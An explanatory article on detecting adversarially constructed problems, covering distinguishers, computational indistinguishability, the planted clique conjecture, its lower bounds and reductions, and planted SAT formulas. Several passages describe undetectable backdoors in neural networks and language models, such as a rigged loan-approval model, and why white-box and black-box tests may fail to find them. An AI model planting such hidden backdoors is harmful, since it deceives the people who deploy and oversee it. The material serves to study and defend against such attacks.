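# Can a model tell whether a hard task was adversarially constructed?

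## What counts as an adversarially constructed task

An adversarially constructed task is a problem that someone has built to defeat, mislead or exploit whoever tries to solve it. Cryptographers routinely build such problems, since a code should be hard for outsiders to break. Statisticians encounter them as tampered data. In machine learning, they are images, prompts and sometimes whole trained models that an attacker has altered to produce wrong outputs. A solver stuck on a hard problem usually cannot see who made it, and would like to know whether the difficulty is natural or deliberate. How much computation that takes depends on exactly what the solver wants to find out.

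### A fact about origin

An instance is a single problem given to a solver, such as a particular graph, formula, prompt or image. Whether an instance is adversarially constructed depends on where it came from, which may not be apparent from the instance itself. Suppose a teacher writes a 600-digit number on the board and asks for its prime factors. The teacher may have multiplied two 300-digit primes, or may have rolled a ten-sided die 600 times and happened to get the same digits. A pupil who studies the number can judge which origin is more likely, but both remain possible.

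Two probability distributions make this precise. The reference distribution $R$ is the assumed source of natural, unmanipulated instances, and $C$ is the constructor's source. If a fraction $q$ of all instances come from the constructor, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a particular instance $x$ is one of them:

$$\Pr[\text{constructed}\mid x]=\frac{q\,C(x)}{q\,C(x)+(1-q)\,R(x)}.$$

This equals 1 only if the natural source could never have produced $x$. Detection is therefore a test between two distributions, and we judge it by how well it performs across many draws from both.

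The algorithm that runs the test is a distinguisher: it takes an instance and outputs 1 for "constructed" or 0 for "natural". Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 on constructed instances than on natural ones:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_A=\Pr_{x\sim C}[A(x)=1]-\Pr_{x\sim R}[A(x)=1].$$

A distinguisher that always outputs 1 has advantage zero, and so does one that flips a coin. Statisticians prefer to separate the false-alarm rate on natural instances from the miss rate on constructed ones. The advantage is 1 minus the sum of these two rates.

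### The choice of a natural source

A crude test for the number on the board is to output "constructed" if it has no prime factor below one million. Only about 4 percent of random 600-digit numbers pass this test, while a product of two 300-digit primes always does. The test therefore has an advantage of about 0.96 when the natural instances are numbers rolled with a die. But websites publish products of two large primes as public keys for the RSA cryptosystem. If the natural instances are honest people's public keys, the test outputs "constructed" on all of them as well, and its advantage drops to zero. Whether the number looks constructed therefore has no definite answer until someone fixes a reference distribution.

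Fixing $R$ determines whose problems count as non-adversarial. Examiners and puzzle-setters also design hard problems on purpose, and a good distinguisher will flag their problems as adversarial unless $R$ includes them. Fixing $R$ also requires describing the natural source of tasks, which may not be possible. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, remarks that the inputs arising in practice often follow distributions that are hard to characterise. Theorists mostly work with sources that are easy to describe, such as random graphs or Gaussian noise. We can apply a theorem about random graphs to the messages a chatbot receives only as far as we can argue that the two are alike.

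The definition must also specify where the constructor $C$ comes from. A test that detects one constructor's tasks may miss another's, and a real adversary can study the test before choosing $C$.

### What any test can do, given enough data

The largest advantage that any distinguisher can reach, with unlimited computing time, is the total variation distance between the two sources:

$$d_{TV}(C,R)=\max_S\,\bigl(C(S)-R(S)\bigr)=\tfrac12\sum_x|C(x)-R(x)|,$$

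where $S$ ranges over all sets of instances. The best distinguisher outputs 1 exactly when $C(x)>R(x)$.

For example, let $R$ be a fair coin and $C$ a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51. On a single flip the best advantage is 0.01, which is nearly useless. Over $n$ flips the expected number of heads is $0.5n$ or $0.51n$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt n/2$ in both cases. The best cutoff is halfway between these means, at $0.505n$ heads, which is $0.01\sqrt n$ standard deviations from each. The advantage is roughly $2\Phi(0.01\sqrt n)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

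| Flips | Best advantage (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 |
| 40,000 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 0.998 |

As a rule of thumb, a bias of size $\varepsilon$ becomes visible after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ coin flips. A solver usually gets only one instance, but one instance can contain many flips. A graph on 1,000 vertices has 499,500 possible edges, each present or absent. If a constructor drew each edge with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, anyone who counted the edges could detect the bias, since that takes only about 10,000 flips. More careful constructors keep the total inconspicuous and add structure that counting edges does not reveal. In the planted clique problem, for example, they hide a fully connected group of vertices in a random graph.

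Some tampering escapes every test, however long the test runs. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples*, considers an adversary who sees $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution and may then move each one up or down by a fixed amount $a$, or leave it alone. The adversary knows the test, and the detector must keep its false alarm rate below a set level, such as 5 percent. Seeing the data first makes the adversary much harder to catch, because upward moves can cancel downward ones. If the adversary had to add $a$ to every draw before seeing the data, the average would shift and the tampering would be easy to detect.

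The detector can still use one test. It divides the number line into intervals of length $a$, with one centred on zero, and colours them alternately black and white, with black at zero. Every move of length $a$ takes a point from one colour to the other. The normal distribution puts slightly more weight on black than on white, by an amount $G(a)$, so an adversary who moves every observation reverses the imbalance. To preserve the colour counts, the adversary must move equally many black and white points. The white ones run out first, so a fraction $G(a)$ of the sample has to stay where it was. In a large sample, the adversary is detectable if the unmoved fraction is smaller than $G(a)$ and undetectable if it is larger. For moves of one standard deviation, $G(a)$ is only about 0.009, so the adversary can shift 99 percent of the data that far without being detected.

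Smirnov also lets the moves shrink as the sample grows, with $a=c/\sqrt{\ln n}$. If the adversary has to move every observation, detection is possible when $c>\pi$. When $c<\pi/\sqrt2$, it is impossible even with unlimited computation, because the observations don't contain enough information. The range between is unsettled. The value $\pi$ follows from the coin. For small $a$ the excess $G(a)$ is close to $\tfrac4\pi e^{-\pi^2/2a^2}$, which here equals $\tfrac4\pi n^{-\pi^2/2c^2}$. A bias is detectable in $n$ flips only if it is larger than about $n^{-1/2}$, which requires $c>\pi$. For a million observations, the two thresholds correspond to moves of roughly 0.85 and 0.60 standard deviations, if the asymptotic result is applied at a finite size.

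### What an affordable test can do

Usually the information is there and the trouble is the cost of extracting it. The best distinguisher compares $C(x)$ with $R(x)$, and for a large instance nobody may know how to compute either number before the sun burns out. Complexity theorists therefore restrict attention to polynomial-time algorithms, whose number of steps stays below some fixed power of the instance size $n$. They treat an advantage as negligible if it eventually falls below every inverse power of $n$: for each constant $k$, it is smaller than $n^{-k}$ once $n$ is large enough. So $2^{-n}$ is negligible and $n^{-100}$ is not. Two sources, now with one distribution for each size, are computationally indistinguishable if for every polynomial-time distinguisher $A$

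$$\bigl|\Pr_{x\sim C_n}[A(x)=1]-\Pr_{x\sim R_n}[A(x)=1]\bigr|\le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

The total variation distance between such sources can be close to 1. A solver with unlimited computation could then tell them apart almost perfectly, while a feasible solver would do no better than guessing. A related but weaker concept is the statistical-computational gap, the range in which unlimited computation would detect hidden structure but no known efficient algorithm does.

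Unlike in the coin example, seeing many instances does not make detection feasible here. If we replace $t$ natural instances with constructed ones, one at a time, a distinguisher's advantage in telling the first batch from the last is at most the sum of its advantages at each swap. That sum is at most $t$ times the best advantage on a single instance, provided both sources are easy to sample. With a single-instance advantage of $2^{-100}$, the total advantage over a million instances is at most about $2^{-80}$.

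These definitions describe how difficulty grows with input size, not how hard a problem is at any particular size. For example, theorists had long relied on the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of three-part logical conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables, takes time exponential in $n$. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic method with a proof formalised in the proof checker Lean. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so it doesn't make any formula that fits in a computer easier to solve. Conversely, a problem can be hard in the limit but easy at the size the solver faces.

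No one has proved, without assumptions, that two easily sampled sources can be far apart and still computationally indistinguishable. Such a proof would show that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Whether P differs from NP was still an open question in December 2026.

### What the constructor is after

Impagliazzo imagines that Professor Grouse, the teacher who had the young Gauss add the numbers from 1 to 100, wants revenge and looks for problems that will humiliate Gauss in front of the class. What Grouse can achieve depends on which complexity assumptions are true.

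Grouse could try to humiliate Gauss with a problem that is hard for everyone, but the humiliation would be incomplete if Grouse couldn't solve it either. This is the situation in the world Impagliazzo names Pessiland, where hard problems are easy to produce but nobody can produce one together with its solution. Grouse would do better with a problem that only its maker can solve. That requires a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Grouse picks the solution first and computes the problem from it. The solution is then a trapdoor, meaning secret information that is created with a problem and makes it easy for its maker. Grouse may also want a problem that is hard for Gauss in particular. Where public-key cryptography exists, Grouse can talk openly in class and still enable every pupil except Gauss to solve the problem. In machine learning, attackers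 can make a problem hard for a particular model by exploiting its quirks.

The constructor's remaining aim is a confident wrong answer. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) imagine a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest consultancy. The consultancy has built the model so that certain small changes to an application, such as a slightly different salary or address, guarantee approval. The changed application doesn't look difficult, and the model shows no uncertainty about it. Impagliazzo distinguishes algorithms that either answer correctly or output a question mark from those that are right on most instances and silently wrong on the rest. A constructor can make the first kind output a question mark, but can get a wrong answer only from the second.

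All of these aims require instances that the constructor can produce, so worst-case hardness is of little use to an adversary. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances. It is hard on average, relative to a given distribution, if every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of the instances drawn from it. A problem can be hard in the worst case without being hard on average. In the world Impagliazzo names Heuristica, hard instances exist but finding them is intractable. In his example, the teacher Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes his student Gauss a day to solve, and a year to find one that takes him a month.

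Defining "easy on average" takes some care, and Bogdanov and Trevisan warn in *Average-Case Complexity* (2006) that even the elementary notions involve surprisingly subtle difficulties. Average running time is unsuitable because squaring the running time can turn a polynomial average into an exponential one. For example, an algorithm that takes $n$ steps on all but a $2^{-n}$ fraction of inputs, and $2^n$ steps on the rest, averages about $n+1$ steps, but the average of the square of its running time exceeds $2^n$. Leonid Levin's definition, which Impagliazzo defends, instead limits how common slow instances can be. Instances that take the solver $T$ steps must be so rare that the poser needs at least some fixed power of $T$ steps to find one by random sampling. The poser then never has more than a polynomial advantage.

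If the reference distribution nearly always yields easy instances, a solver that gets stuck has some evidence that somebody searched for a hard one, but difficulty is no evidence of this if natural instances are already hard on average.

### What the solver can see, and what it wants

What the bank can detect also depends on its access to the model. With black-box access it sees only inputs and outputs, while white-box access also includes the weights and architecture. A backdoor is a hidden property that lets a model's maker change its output on chosen inputs. A clumsy one might make the model approve any application that contains a secret password and otherwise behave normally. Tests on past applications will almost certainly never include the password, but anyone who reads the model's code will see it. Kalavasis and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can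 distinguish honestly trained models from backdoored ones, and they define this separately for each kind of access. The instance is now the model itself, and the reference distribution is the distribution of models that honest training produces, which vary because the starting weights are random.

The bank might want to learn whether the model is rigged, find the password, or just make sound lending decisions whatever the consultancy did. Succeeding at one doesn't guarantee succeeding at the others. Someone who finds hidden structure has normally also detected that it was planted, provided natural instances rarely contain anything similar. Detection often takes much less work than finding the structure. For example, the million-factor test can show that the teacher's number is probably a product of large primes, but it doesn't help find them.

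A solver may be able to answer correctly without detecting the tampering or identifying which observations were moved. Suppose the solver's task in Smirnov's setting is only to report the average of the original sample. The adversary can move 99 percent of the observations undetected, and the solver will never learn which ones. But the solver can use the average of the tampered sample as a test, so an attack that passes every test cannot have shifted that average further than ordinary sampling error would.

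## The planted clique problem

A clique is a set of vertices in a graph with an edge between every two of them. In the planted clique problem, a constructor draws a random graph, secretly picks some of its vertices and adds every missing edge among them. The solver sees only the finished graph and has to decide whether anyone tampered with it. Mark Jerrum and Luděk Kučera independently posed versions of the problem in the 1990s. It has since become the standard example of how tampering can leave ample evidence even when no known efficient algorithm can detect it.

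The reference distribution, $G(n,1/2)$, generates a graph on $n$ vertices by joining each pair independently with probability $1/2$. The constructor uses a planted distribution, which draws a natural-looking instance and hides chosen structure in it. In this problem the planted distribution is $G(n,1/2,k)$, which draws a graph from $G(n,1/2)$, chooses $k$ vertices uniformly at random, and joins them all to one another to form a clique. Detection means telling the two distributions apart, and recovery means identifying the $k$ vertices.

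### How large the clique has to be

Random graphs contain cliques of their own. The expected number of cliques with $m$ vertices is

$$\binom{n}{m}\,2^{-m(m-1)/2},$$

since there are $\binom nm$ candidate sets and each needs $m(m-1)/2$ coins to land heads. This number collapses when $m$ gets close to $2\log_2 n$. For a million vertices it is about 131 at $m=33$ and about 1 in 2,200 at $m=34$, so the largest natural clique almost certainly has 33 vertices. A constructor who plants a clique of 33 adds one more to a crowd, and no test will reliably notice.

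Now suppose the constructor plants a clique of 200 vertices. The expected number of natural cliques that large is about $2^{-17{,}159}$, so the total variation distance between the two sources is almost exactly 1. Anyone who found the clique could be certain that it was planted. One way to look for it is to check every set of 34 vertices, but there are roughly $10^{165}$ of them. In general, exhaustive search takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ time, which theorists call quasi-polynomial. This grows faster than any fixed power of $n$ but far more slowly than $2^n$.

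A faster method is to look for vertices with unusually many neighbours. A typical vertex in this graph has 500,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 500. Joining the clique gives a vertex only about 100 more, because about half of its 199 edges to the other members already existed. If a solver lists the 200 vertices with the most neighbours, the list has about a 1 in 12 chance of including any clique members. Kučera observed that this method works once $k$ exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{n\log n}$, when the increase from joining the clique is larger than the largest random fluctuation among all $n$ vertices.

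Counting all the edges detects a planted clique only slightly better than guessing. Planting adds about 9,950 edges, but the total has a standard deviation of about 354,000, so the test has an advantage of 0.011.

Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov (1998), in *Finding a large hidden clique in a random graph*, removed the logarithm from Kučera's threshold. They write the graph as an $n\times n$ table, with a 1 for each edge and a 0 for each missing one, and compute its eigenvalues. The largest is about $n/2$ and reflects only the overall density of edges. Random noise produces eigenvalues up to about $\sqrt n$, and the clique produces one of about $k/2$. If $k\ge 10\sqrt n$, the clique's eigenvalue exceeds the noise and its eigenvector is concentrated on the clique. The algorithm lists the $k$ vertices with the largest entries in that eigenvector, at least five sixths of which are in the clique.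 It then outputs every vertex adjacent to at least three quarters of the list. Clique members qualify because they have at least $5k/6$ neighbours on the list. Other vertices have about $k/2$ neighbours in the clique and at most $k/6$ among the non-members on the list, for a total of at most about $2k/3$. In the example with a clique of 200 vertices, however, the clique's eigenvalue would be about 100, well below the noise, which reaches 1,000.

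Alon and colleagues also found a way to reach smaller cliques by guessing a few members first. Four members of the 200-clique have the other 196 as common neighbours, along with about 62,500 outsiders, since each outsider is adjacent to all four with probability 1/16. In the graph formed by these common neighbours, the size of the remaining clique is 0.78 times the square root of the number of vertices, up from 0.2 in the full graph. That is large enough for a message-passing algorithm by Deshpande and Montanari, which repeatedly updates estimates at each vertex of which neighbours are members. Random guesses hit four members often enough that the procedure takes about $n^4$ steps. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, reduce this to about $n^{3.25}$ by counting small patterns in the graph. For a million vertices,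 that is $3\times10^{19}$ steps instead of $10^{24}$, ignoring constants.

| Clique size | At n = 1,000,000 | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| just above the natural maximum | 34 | exhaustive search | $n^{O(\log n)}$ |
| $0.33\sqrt n$ | 332 | pattern counts (Kunisky and Mao) | $n^{2.37}$ |
| $0.61\sqrt n$ | 607 | message passing | $n^2\log n$ |
| $10\sqrt n$ | 10,000 | second eigenvector (Alon and colleagues) | $n^3$ |
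| constant × $\sqrt{n\log n}$ | about 9,000 | counting neighbours | $n^2$ |

The last two rows are out of order at this size because the constant 10 comes from a proof that was not meant to give a tight bound.

A planted clique of 200 vertices in a million defeats the simple tests, but theorists define hardness by how the clique's size grows with $n$, which a single graph can't show. Here 200 is both $0.2\sqrt n$ and about $n^{0.38}$. As the graphs grow, polynomial-time algorithms will keep finding the clique if the constructor keeps its size at $0.2\sqrt n$, but no known polynomial-time algorithm will if the constructor keeps it at $n^{0.38}$.

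### The conjecture

The planted clique conjecture is that nothing efficient works below the square-root scale. Havlicek, Docter and Khot (2026), in *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements*, give the detection version as follows. For every fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/2, with $k=\lfloor n^{1/2-\varepsilon}\rfloor$, every randomised polynomial-time algorithm $A$ satisfies

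$$\Bigl|\Pr_{G\sim G(n,1/2,k)}[A(G)=1]-\Pr_{G\sim G(n,1/2)}[A(G)=1]\Bigr|\to 0 .$$

If the conjecture is true, planted clique has a statistical-computational gap for clique sizes $k$ from about $2\log_2 n$ almost to $\sqrt n$. *The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Consequences* (2020) proposes the stronger hypothesis that for some $k=n^\delta$ in this range, no algorithm solves the problem in time $n^{o(\log n)}$, which would make exhaustive search essentially the best method.

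The advantage in the conjecture tends to zero but is not negligible, so the two sources are not computationally indistinguishable in the cryptographic sense. Counting edges has an advantage of order $k^2/n$, a fixed inverse power of $n$. In *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, Hirahara and Shimizu (2024) point out that a 2022 paper assumed a bound of $1/n$ on every efficient test's advantage. Edge counting violates that bound, so the paper's results did not hold until someone weakened the assumption.

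Edge counting also turns out to be the best anyone can do. Nagda and Raghavendra (2025), in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, proved that if the conjecture holds, no efficient test has an advantage above $(1+o(1))\,k^2/(2\sqrt\pi\,n)$. (Their clique has a slightly random size, since each vertex joins independently with probability $k/n$.)

A constructor can remove most of the small amount of evidence that remains. Nagda and Raghavendra describe an efficient way to sample graphs that contain a clique of at least $k$ vertices and that no efficient test detects with an advantage of $n^{-c}$ for any fixed $c > 0$, again assuming the conjecture. They slightly reweight the usual planted distribution until simple statistics such as the edge count match those of a random graph, and then add a little noise that leaves the clique nearly intact. Choosing vertices at random and joining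 them all is therefore not the best way to hide a clique, and a bound proved for that method may overstate how well a detector would do against a more careful constructor.

### What the lower bounds rule out

Nobody has derived the conjecture from a standard assumption such as P ≠ NP. In *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (2016), Barak, Hopkins and colleagues say they think such a derivation is unlikely because the problem concerns average instances. *ETH Hardness for Densest-k-Subgraph with Perfect Completeness* (2015) offered circumstantial support from a related worst-case problem, but it relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. The remaining evidence consists of theorems showing that particular kinds of algorithm fail.

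The oldest result concerns a random walk called Jerrum's Metropolis process, which holds a current clique and repeatedly picks a random vertex. A vertex adjacent to the whole clique joins it, and a vertex already inside leaves with some fixed probability. Over a long enough run the process favours large cliques, as *On the Cryptanalysis via Approximation of Cryptographic Primitives* (2017) explains, so it is a plausible way to find a planted one. Jerrum proved in 1992 that when $k$ is well below $\sqrt n$, there is a starting clique from which the process needs more than polynomial time to reach even a clique slightly larger than $\log_2 n$. But according to *Almost-Linear Planted Cliques Elude the Metropolis Process* (2022), the process also misses planted cliques of almost linear size, such as $n^{0.9}$, which are easy to find by counting neighbours, so its failure on smaller cliques is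 weak evidence of where the problem becomes hard.

Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, rule out a far larger class of algorithms. They use a two-sided version of the problem, in which the constructor joins $k$ vertices on the left to $k$ on the right. Each left vertex supplies one sample, its list of neighbours. A statistical-query algorithm can ask for the average value of any bounded function of a sample, but it gets an answer with limited accuracy and never sees the samples themselves. For $k\le n^{1/2-\delta}$, Feldman and colleagues proved that such an algorithm needs $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ questions, even if the answers are somewhat more accurate than $n$ samples would allow. The proof needs no unproved assumption. Local search, simulated annealing, gradient descent and principal component analysis all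 fit the model. The one exception Feldman and colleagues knew of was Gaussian elimination, which solves linear equations exactly by combining them. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out solving planted clique by Gaussian elimination, though no one has found a way to write the problem as a system of linear equations.

Barak and colleagues studied the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a family of convex optimisation programs. The program at level $d$ runs in time $n^{O(d)}$ and returns an upper bound on the size of the largest clique in a graph. A bound below $k$ would prove that the graph has no planted clique. But on a purely random graph, the bound almost always stays above $n^{1/2-c\sqrt{d/\log n}}$ for some constant $c$, even though the largest clique has only about $2\log_2 n$ vertices. So no fixed level can certify that a random graph has no clique of $k$ vertices when $k$ is much smaller than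 $\sqrt n$. Kunisky and Mao note that this result does not cover clique sizes just below $\sqrt n$.

The proof builds on what a solver with limited time should believe. Suppose Alice plants a clique and asks Bob how likely it is that vertex 17 belongs to it. With unlimited computation, Bob could find the clique and answer 0 or 1. With little time, he should start from $k/n$ and raise his estimate slightly if vertex 17 has unusually many neighbours. Barak and colleagues construct a set of such estimates that agree on average with every simple statistic of planted graphs. They then compute the same estimates on graphs with no planted clique. These estimates describe a clique that doesn't exist, but they satisfy every constraint that the program checks.

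### Low-degree polynomials

The fourth line of evidence also explains where $\sqrt n$ comes from. Write $+1$ for each edge and $-1$ for each missing one, and consider tests that compute a polynomial $f$ of these numbers. If the degree is at most $D$, each term multiplies at most $D$ of them. Nagda and Raghavendra measure the performance of such a test by

$$\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{planted}}[f]-\mathbb E_{\text{random}}[f]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{random}}[f^2]}},$$

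which compares the shift that planting causes with the typical size of $f$ on random graphs.

For planted clique we can work out the best possible value. Pick a small pattern at a particular place in the graph, say a triangle on vertices 3, 8 and 17, and multiply the entries for its edges. On a random graph the product averages zero. On a planted graph it always equals 1 if the whole pattern lies inside the clique and otherwise still averages zero, so its mean is about $(k/n)^v$ for a pattern with $v$ vertices. Products for different patterns are uncorrelated on random graphs, which means the squares of these means simply add up. There are about $n^v/v!$ sets of $v$ vertices. If $g_v$ is the number of ways to draw a permitted pattern on each set, the square of the best performance is about

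$$\sum_{v\ge2}\frac{g_v}{v!}\left(\frac{k^2}{n}\right)^{v}.$$

When $k=n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, each extra vertex contributes a factor of $n^{-2\varepsilon}$, and the sum vanishes even for degrees of order $\log n$. The low-degree conjecture is that, for many natural problems, if polynomials of degree $O(\log n)$ fail, so does every polynomial-time test.

Kunisky and Mao use the same kind of sum to design algorithms. At $k=\lambda\sqrt n$ the factor $k^2/n$ is $\lambda^2$, so the evidence accumulates if the number of patterns grows fast enough to compensate. If a solver counts only connected patterns from a family with about $c^v\,v!$ members on $v$ labelled vertices, the count detects the clique whenever $\lambda>1/\sqrt c$. For trees $c$ is $e$, which gives $0.61\sqrt n$, the same threshold as message passing. A family of slightly more tangled patterns has $c\approx9.07$ and gives $0.33\sqrt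 n$. Richer families reach any fixed multiple of $\sqrt n$, but the counts take longer to compute, with an exponent that grows roughly like $2\log_2(1/\lambda)$. Counting trees after guessing a few clique members, as Kunisky and Mao do for cliques as small as the 200-clique, needs an exponent of only about $\log_2(1/\lambda)$. Some very rich families would reveal cliques far below $\sqrt n$, and the only obstacle is computing the counts.

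The low-degree conjecture has known failures. Low-degree polynomials, like statistical queries, miss algebraic structure that Gaussian elimination finds immediately, so theorists usually confine the conjecture to problems with some noise and symmetry. Even with those restrictions, stronger forms can fail. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refutes the version that extends the prediction from polynomial to quasi-polynomial time. Nagda and Raghavendra report that another strengthening, due to Moitra and Wein, is false as first stated for planted clique itself, though the reasons are technical and restricting the tests may repair it. We should therefore treat a low-degree bound as a prediction with a good record on problems without hidden algebraic structure.

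All four kinds of evidence concern classical computers. Havlicek and colleagues note that no one knows whether similar barriers hold for quantum algorithms that receive a single ordinary graph.

### Detecting, finding and certifying

An algorithm that finds the clique also detects it. The converse is less obvious, since a test might correctly judge whether a graph has a planted clique without locating it. Hirahara and Shimizu proved that the detection and search versions of the conjecture are equivalent. If some efficient algorithm could detect cliques below the square-root scale with an advantage of 1/3, then some efficient algorithm could find them with probability 1/2, though perhaps at a slightly different clique size.

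The full list has eleven equivalent statements. The one that appears weakest is that every efficient algorithm has at least some exponentially small probability of failing to find the clique. One of the strongest is that every efficient algorithm succeeds with probability below $n^{-c}$, for every constant $c$. The proof connects them mainly through two simple reductions.

The first reduction shrinks the graph. It starts with a test whose advantage is weak but noticeably better than that of edge counting. Given a larger graph, it draws many random subsets of the vertices, runs the test on each resulting small graph, and compares the share flagged with the share flagged among fresh random graphs. If the large graph contains a clique, the small ones contain pieces of it. Because the subsets overlap so little, the average result is extremely reliable, and even a weak advantage is enough to detect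 the clique with near certainty.

The second reduction applies to an algorithm that finds planted cliques only once in $n^c$ attempts. It shuffles the vertices of the given graph, places the graph at a random position inside a somewhat larger random graph, and runs the algorithm. After about $n^c$ attempts, each with a new embedding, the algorithm will probably have found the clique. This works for finding a clique but not for detecting whether one was planted, because it relies on recognising when an attempt has succeeded.

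Detection and recovery still differ in how often an efficient algorithm can succeed. Under the conjecture, an efficient solver can detect the clique with an advantage of order $k^2/n$ but cannot find it with any inverse-polynomial probability. It can't even find a fragment slightly larger than the natural maximum of $2\log_2 n$. The gap is wider in related problems. If the constructor only makes the hidden group denser than the rest, instead of fully connected, detection and recovery appear to become feasible at different signal strengths. *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique* (2023) derives this difference from forms of the planted clique conjecture.

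A third task is to certify that a graph has no planted clique. Someone with unlimited computing power can easily convince a sceptic that a graph contains a planted clique by pointing to it. Alon and colleagues relay Michael Saks's question of whether the same person could convince the sceptic that a graph is purely random. For $k$ well below $\sqrt n$, they knew of no short proof that the sceptic could check. Finding such proofs efficiently is at least as hard as detecting a planted clique, because an algorithm that certifies most random graphs and never certifies a planted one is already a good detection test. Someone who honestly supplies random graphs may therefore have no practical way to prove, from the graph alone, that they planted nothing.

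### Hardness that carries over

Theorists use planted clique mainly to show that other problems are hard. They look for a fast way to turn a graph into an instance of the other problem, so that an efficient solver for that problem could also detect planted cliques. Strelchuk, Subramanian and Wesołowski (2026) give an unusually simple example in *Average-case hardness of Betti number estimation*. Betti numbers count the holes of each dimension in a shape, and one can build a shape from a graph by filling in its cliques, so that three vertices give a triangle, four give a solid tetrahedron, and so on. If everything above dimension $k-2$ is left out, a planted clique of $k$ vertices becomes a hollow shell and contributes one hole. A random graph has no cliques close to that size, so it has no hole of that dimension. Estimating the number of holes to within one half would therefore detect the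 clique. Strelchuk and colleagues don't claim that these graphs resemble the data people usually analyse this way.

Ordinary principal component analysis looks for the direction in which a cloud of data points varies most. Sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA, assumes that this direction involves only $s$ of the $d$ coordinates. In the detection version, the data come either from a reference distribution with $d$ independent normal coordinates of variance 1, or from one that the constructor has stretched slightly along a secret sparse direction. For a fixed amount of stretching, trying every set of $s$ coordinates can detect it from about $s\log d$ samples, while the known efficient methods need about $s^2$. With a million coordinates and $s=100$, that is roughly 1,400 samples against 10,000, ignoring constants.

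Berthet and Rigollet showed in 2013 that closing this gap would refute the planted clique conjecture. Roughly, they split the graph's vertices into two halves and make a table with a row for each vertex in one half and a column for each vertex in the other. They enter $+1$ for an edge and $-1$ for a missing one, flip the signs of each whole row at random, and treat the rows as data points. For a random graph, the entries are independent coin flips. If the graph contains a clique, each member's row has the same entry in all of the clique's columns, so those columns are correlated, and the data vary more along a direction that involves only them.

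In the graph with a million vertices and a clique of 200, about 100 rows and 100 columns of a 500,000 by 500,000 table belong to the clique. The variance along the secret direction is about 2 percent above normal. Ordinary principal component analysis cannot detect this, because with as many coordinates as samples it will find directions with nearly four times the normal variance by chance. A sparse method that exploited the small number of columns involved and worked with far fewer than $s^2$ samples would detect cliques below the square-root scale. Because the table contains coin flips rather than Gaussian variables, Berthet and Rigollet require the detector to handle a broader class of noise. Cryptographers later used the same hardness to hide a backdoor in a trained model.

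Cryptographers would like to use planted clique more directly. Planting a clique already looks like a one-way function, because planting is easy and finding the clique appears to be hard. Public-key encryption requires more, because strangers must be able to use the constructor's graph to encrypt messages that only the constructor can read. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) builds such a scheme from two assumptions. The first is a stronger planted clique conjecture that also covers algorithms taking slightly more than polynomial time, $n^{\log^\alpha n}$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The second is that noisy k-LIN is hard. In that problem, a solver is given a list of linear equations, each involving only $k$ of the unknowns, and must tell whether a few of the answers are corrupted or all of them are random. Noisy k-LIN is related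 to planted formulas, in which a constructor writes logical conditions that a chosen solution satisfies.

Ghosal and colleagues' scheme uses a graph to determine which unknowns appear in which equations. If the graph is purely random, every small group of equations involves many different unknowns, and the second assumption then implies that the encrypted messages look random. The constructor instead starts from a graph with a planted clique, which serves as the trapdoor for decryption. An eavesdropper who cannot detect the clique cannot tell the real key from one built on a purely random graph, so the messages stay hidden. Neither assumption was previously known to yield public-key encryption at the strengths used in the scheme, and building it from planted clique alone is still an open problem.

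## Problems built around a hidden solution

A setter who wants a hard problem with a known answer can start from the answer, as Grouse does with a one-way function. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) credits Impagliazzo with observing that any other method would also yield a one-way function. If a procedure turns random coin flips into hard problems with their solutions, the map from coin flips to problems must be hard to invert, because anyone who recovered suitable coin flips could rerun the procedure and read off a solution. However, the finished problem may not look natural, and simple ways of planting a solution leave traces.

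### Planted formulas

A 3-SAT formula on $n$ variables is a set of conditions called clauses. Each clause contains three literals, which are variables or their negations, and at least one of them has to be true. In the reference distribution, the variables and signs in each clause are random. Above about 4.27 clauses per variable, such formulas almost certainly have no solution. Jia, Moore and Strain (2005) point out in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* that just below this threshold, checking which large formulas have a solution takes too long. The obvious alternative to checking is to pick a random assignment $A$ and draw clauses only from those that $A$ satisfies.

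Three variables can appear in a clause with eight sign patterns, and $A$ violates only the one that makes all three literals false. The other seven patterns contain 21 literals, and $A$ makes 12 of them true, or 4 in 7. A solver can therefore guess each variable's value from the sign it appears with most often. At 4.27 clauses per variable, this method guesses about 70 percent of the variables correctly, and at 400 it would probably guess all of a million variables correctly.

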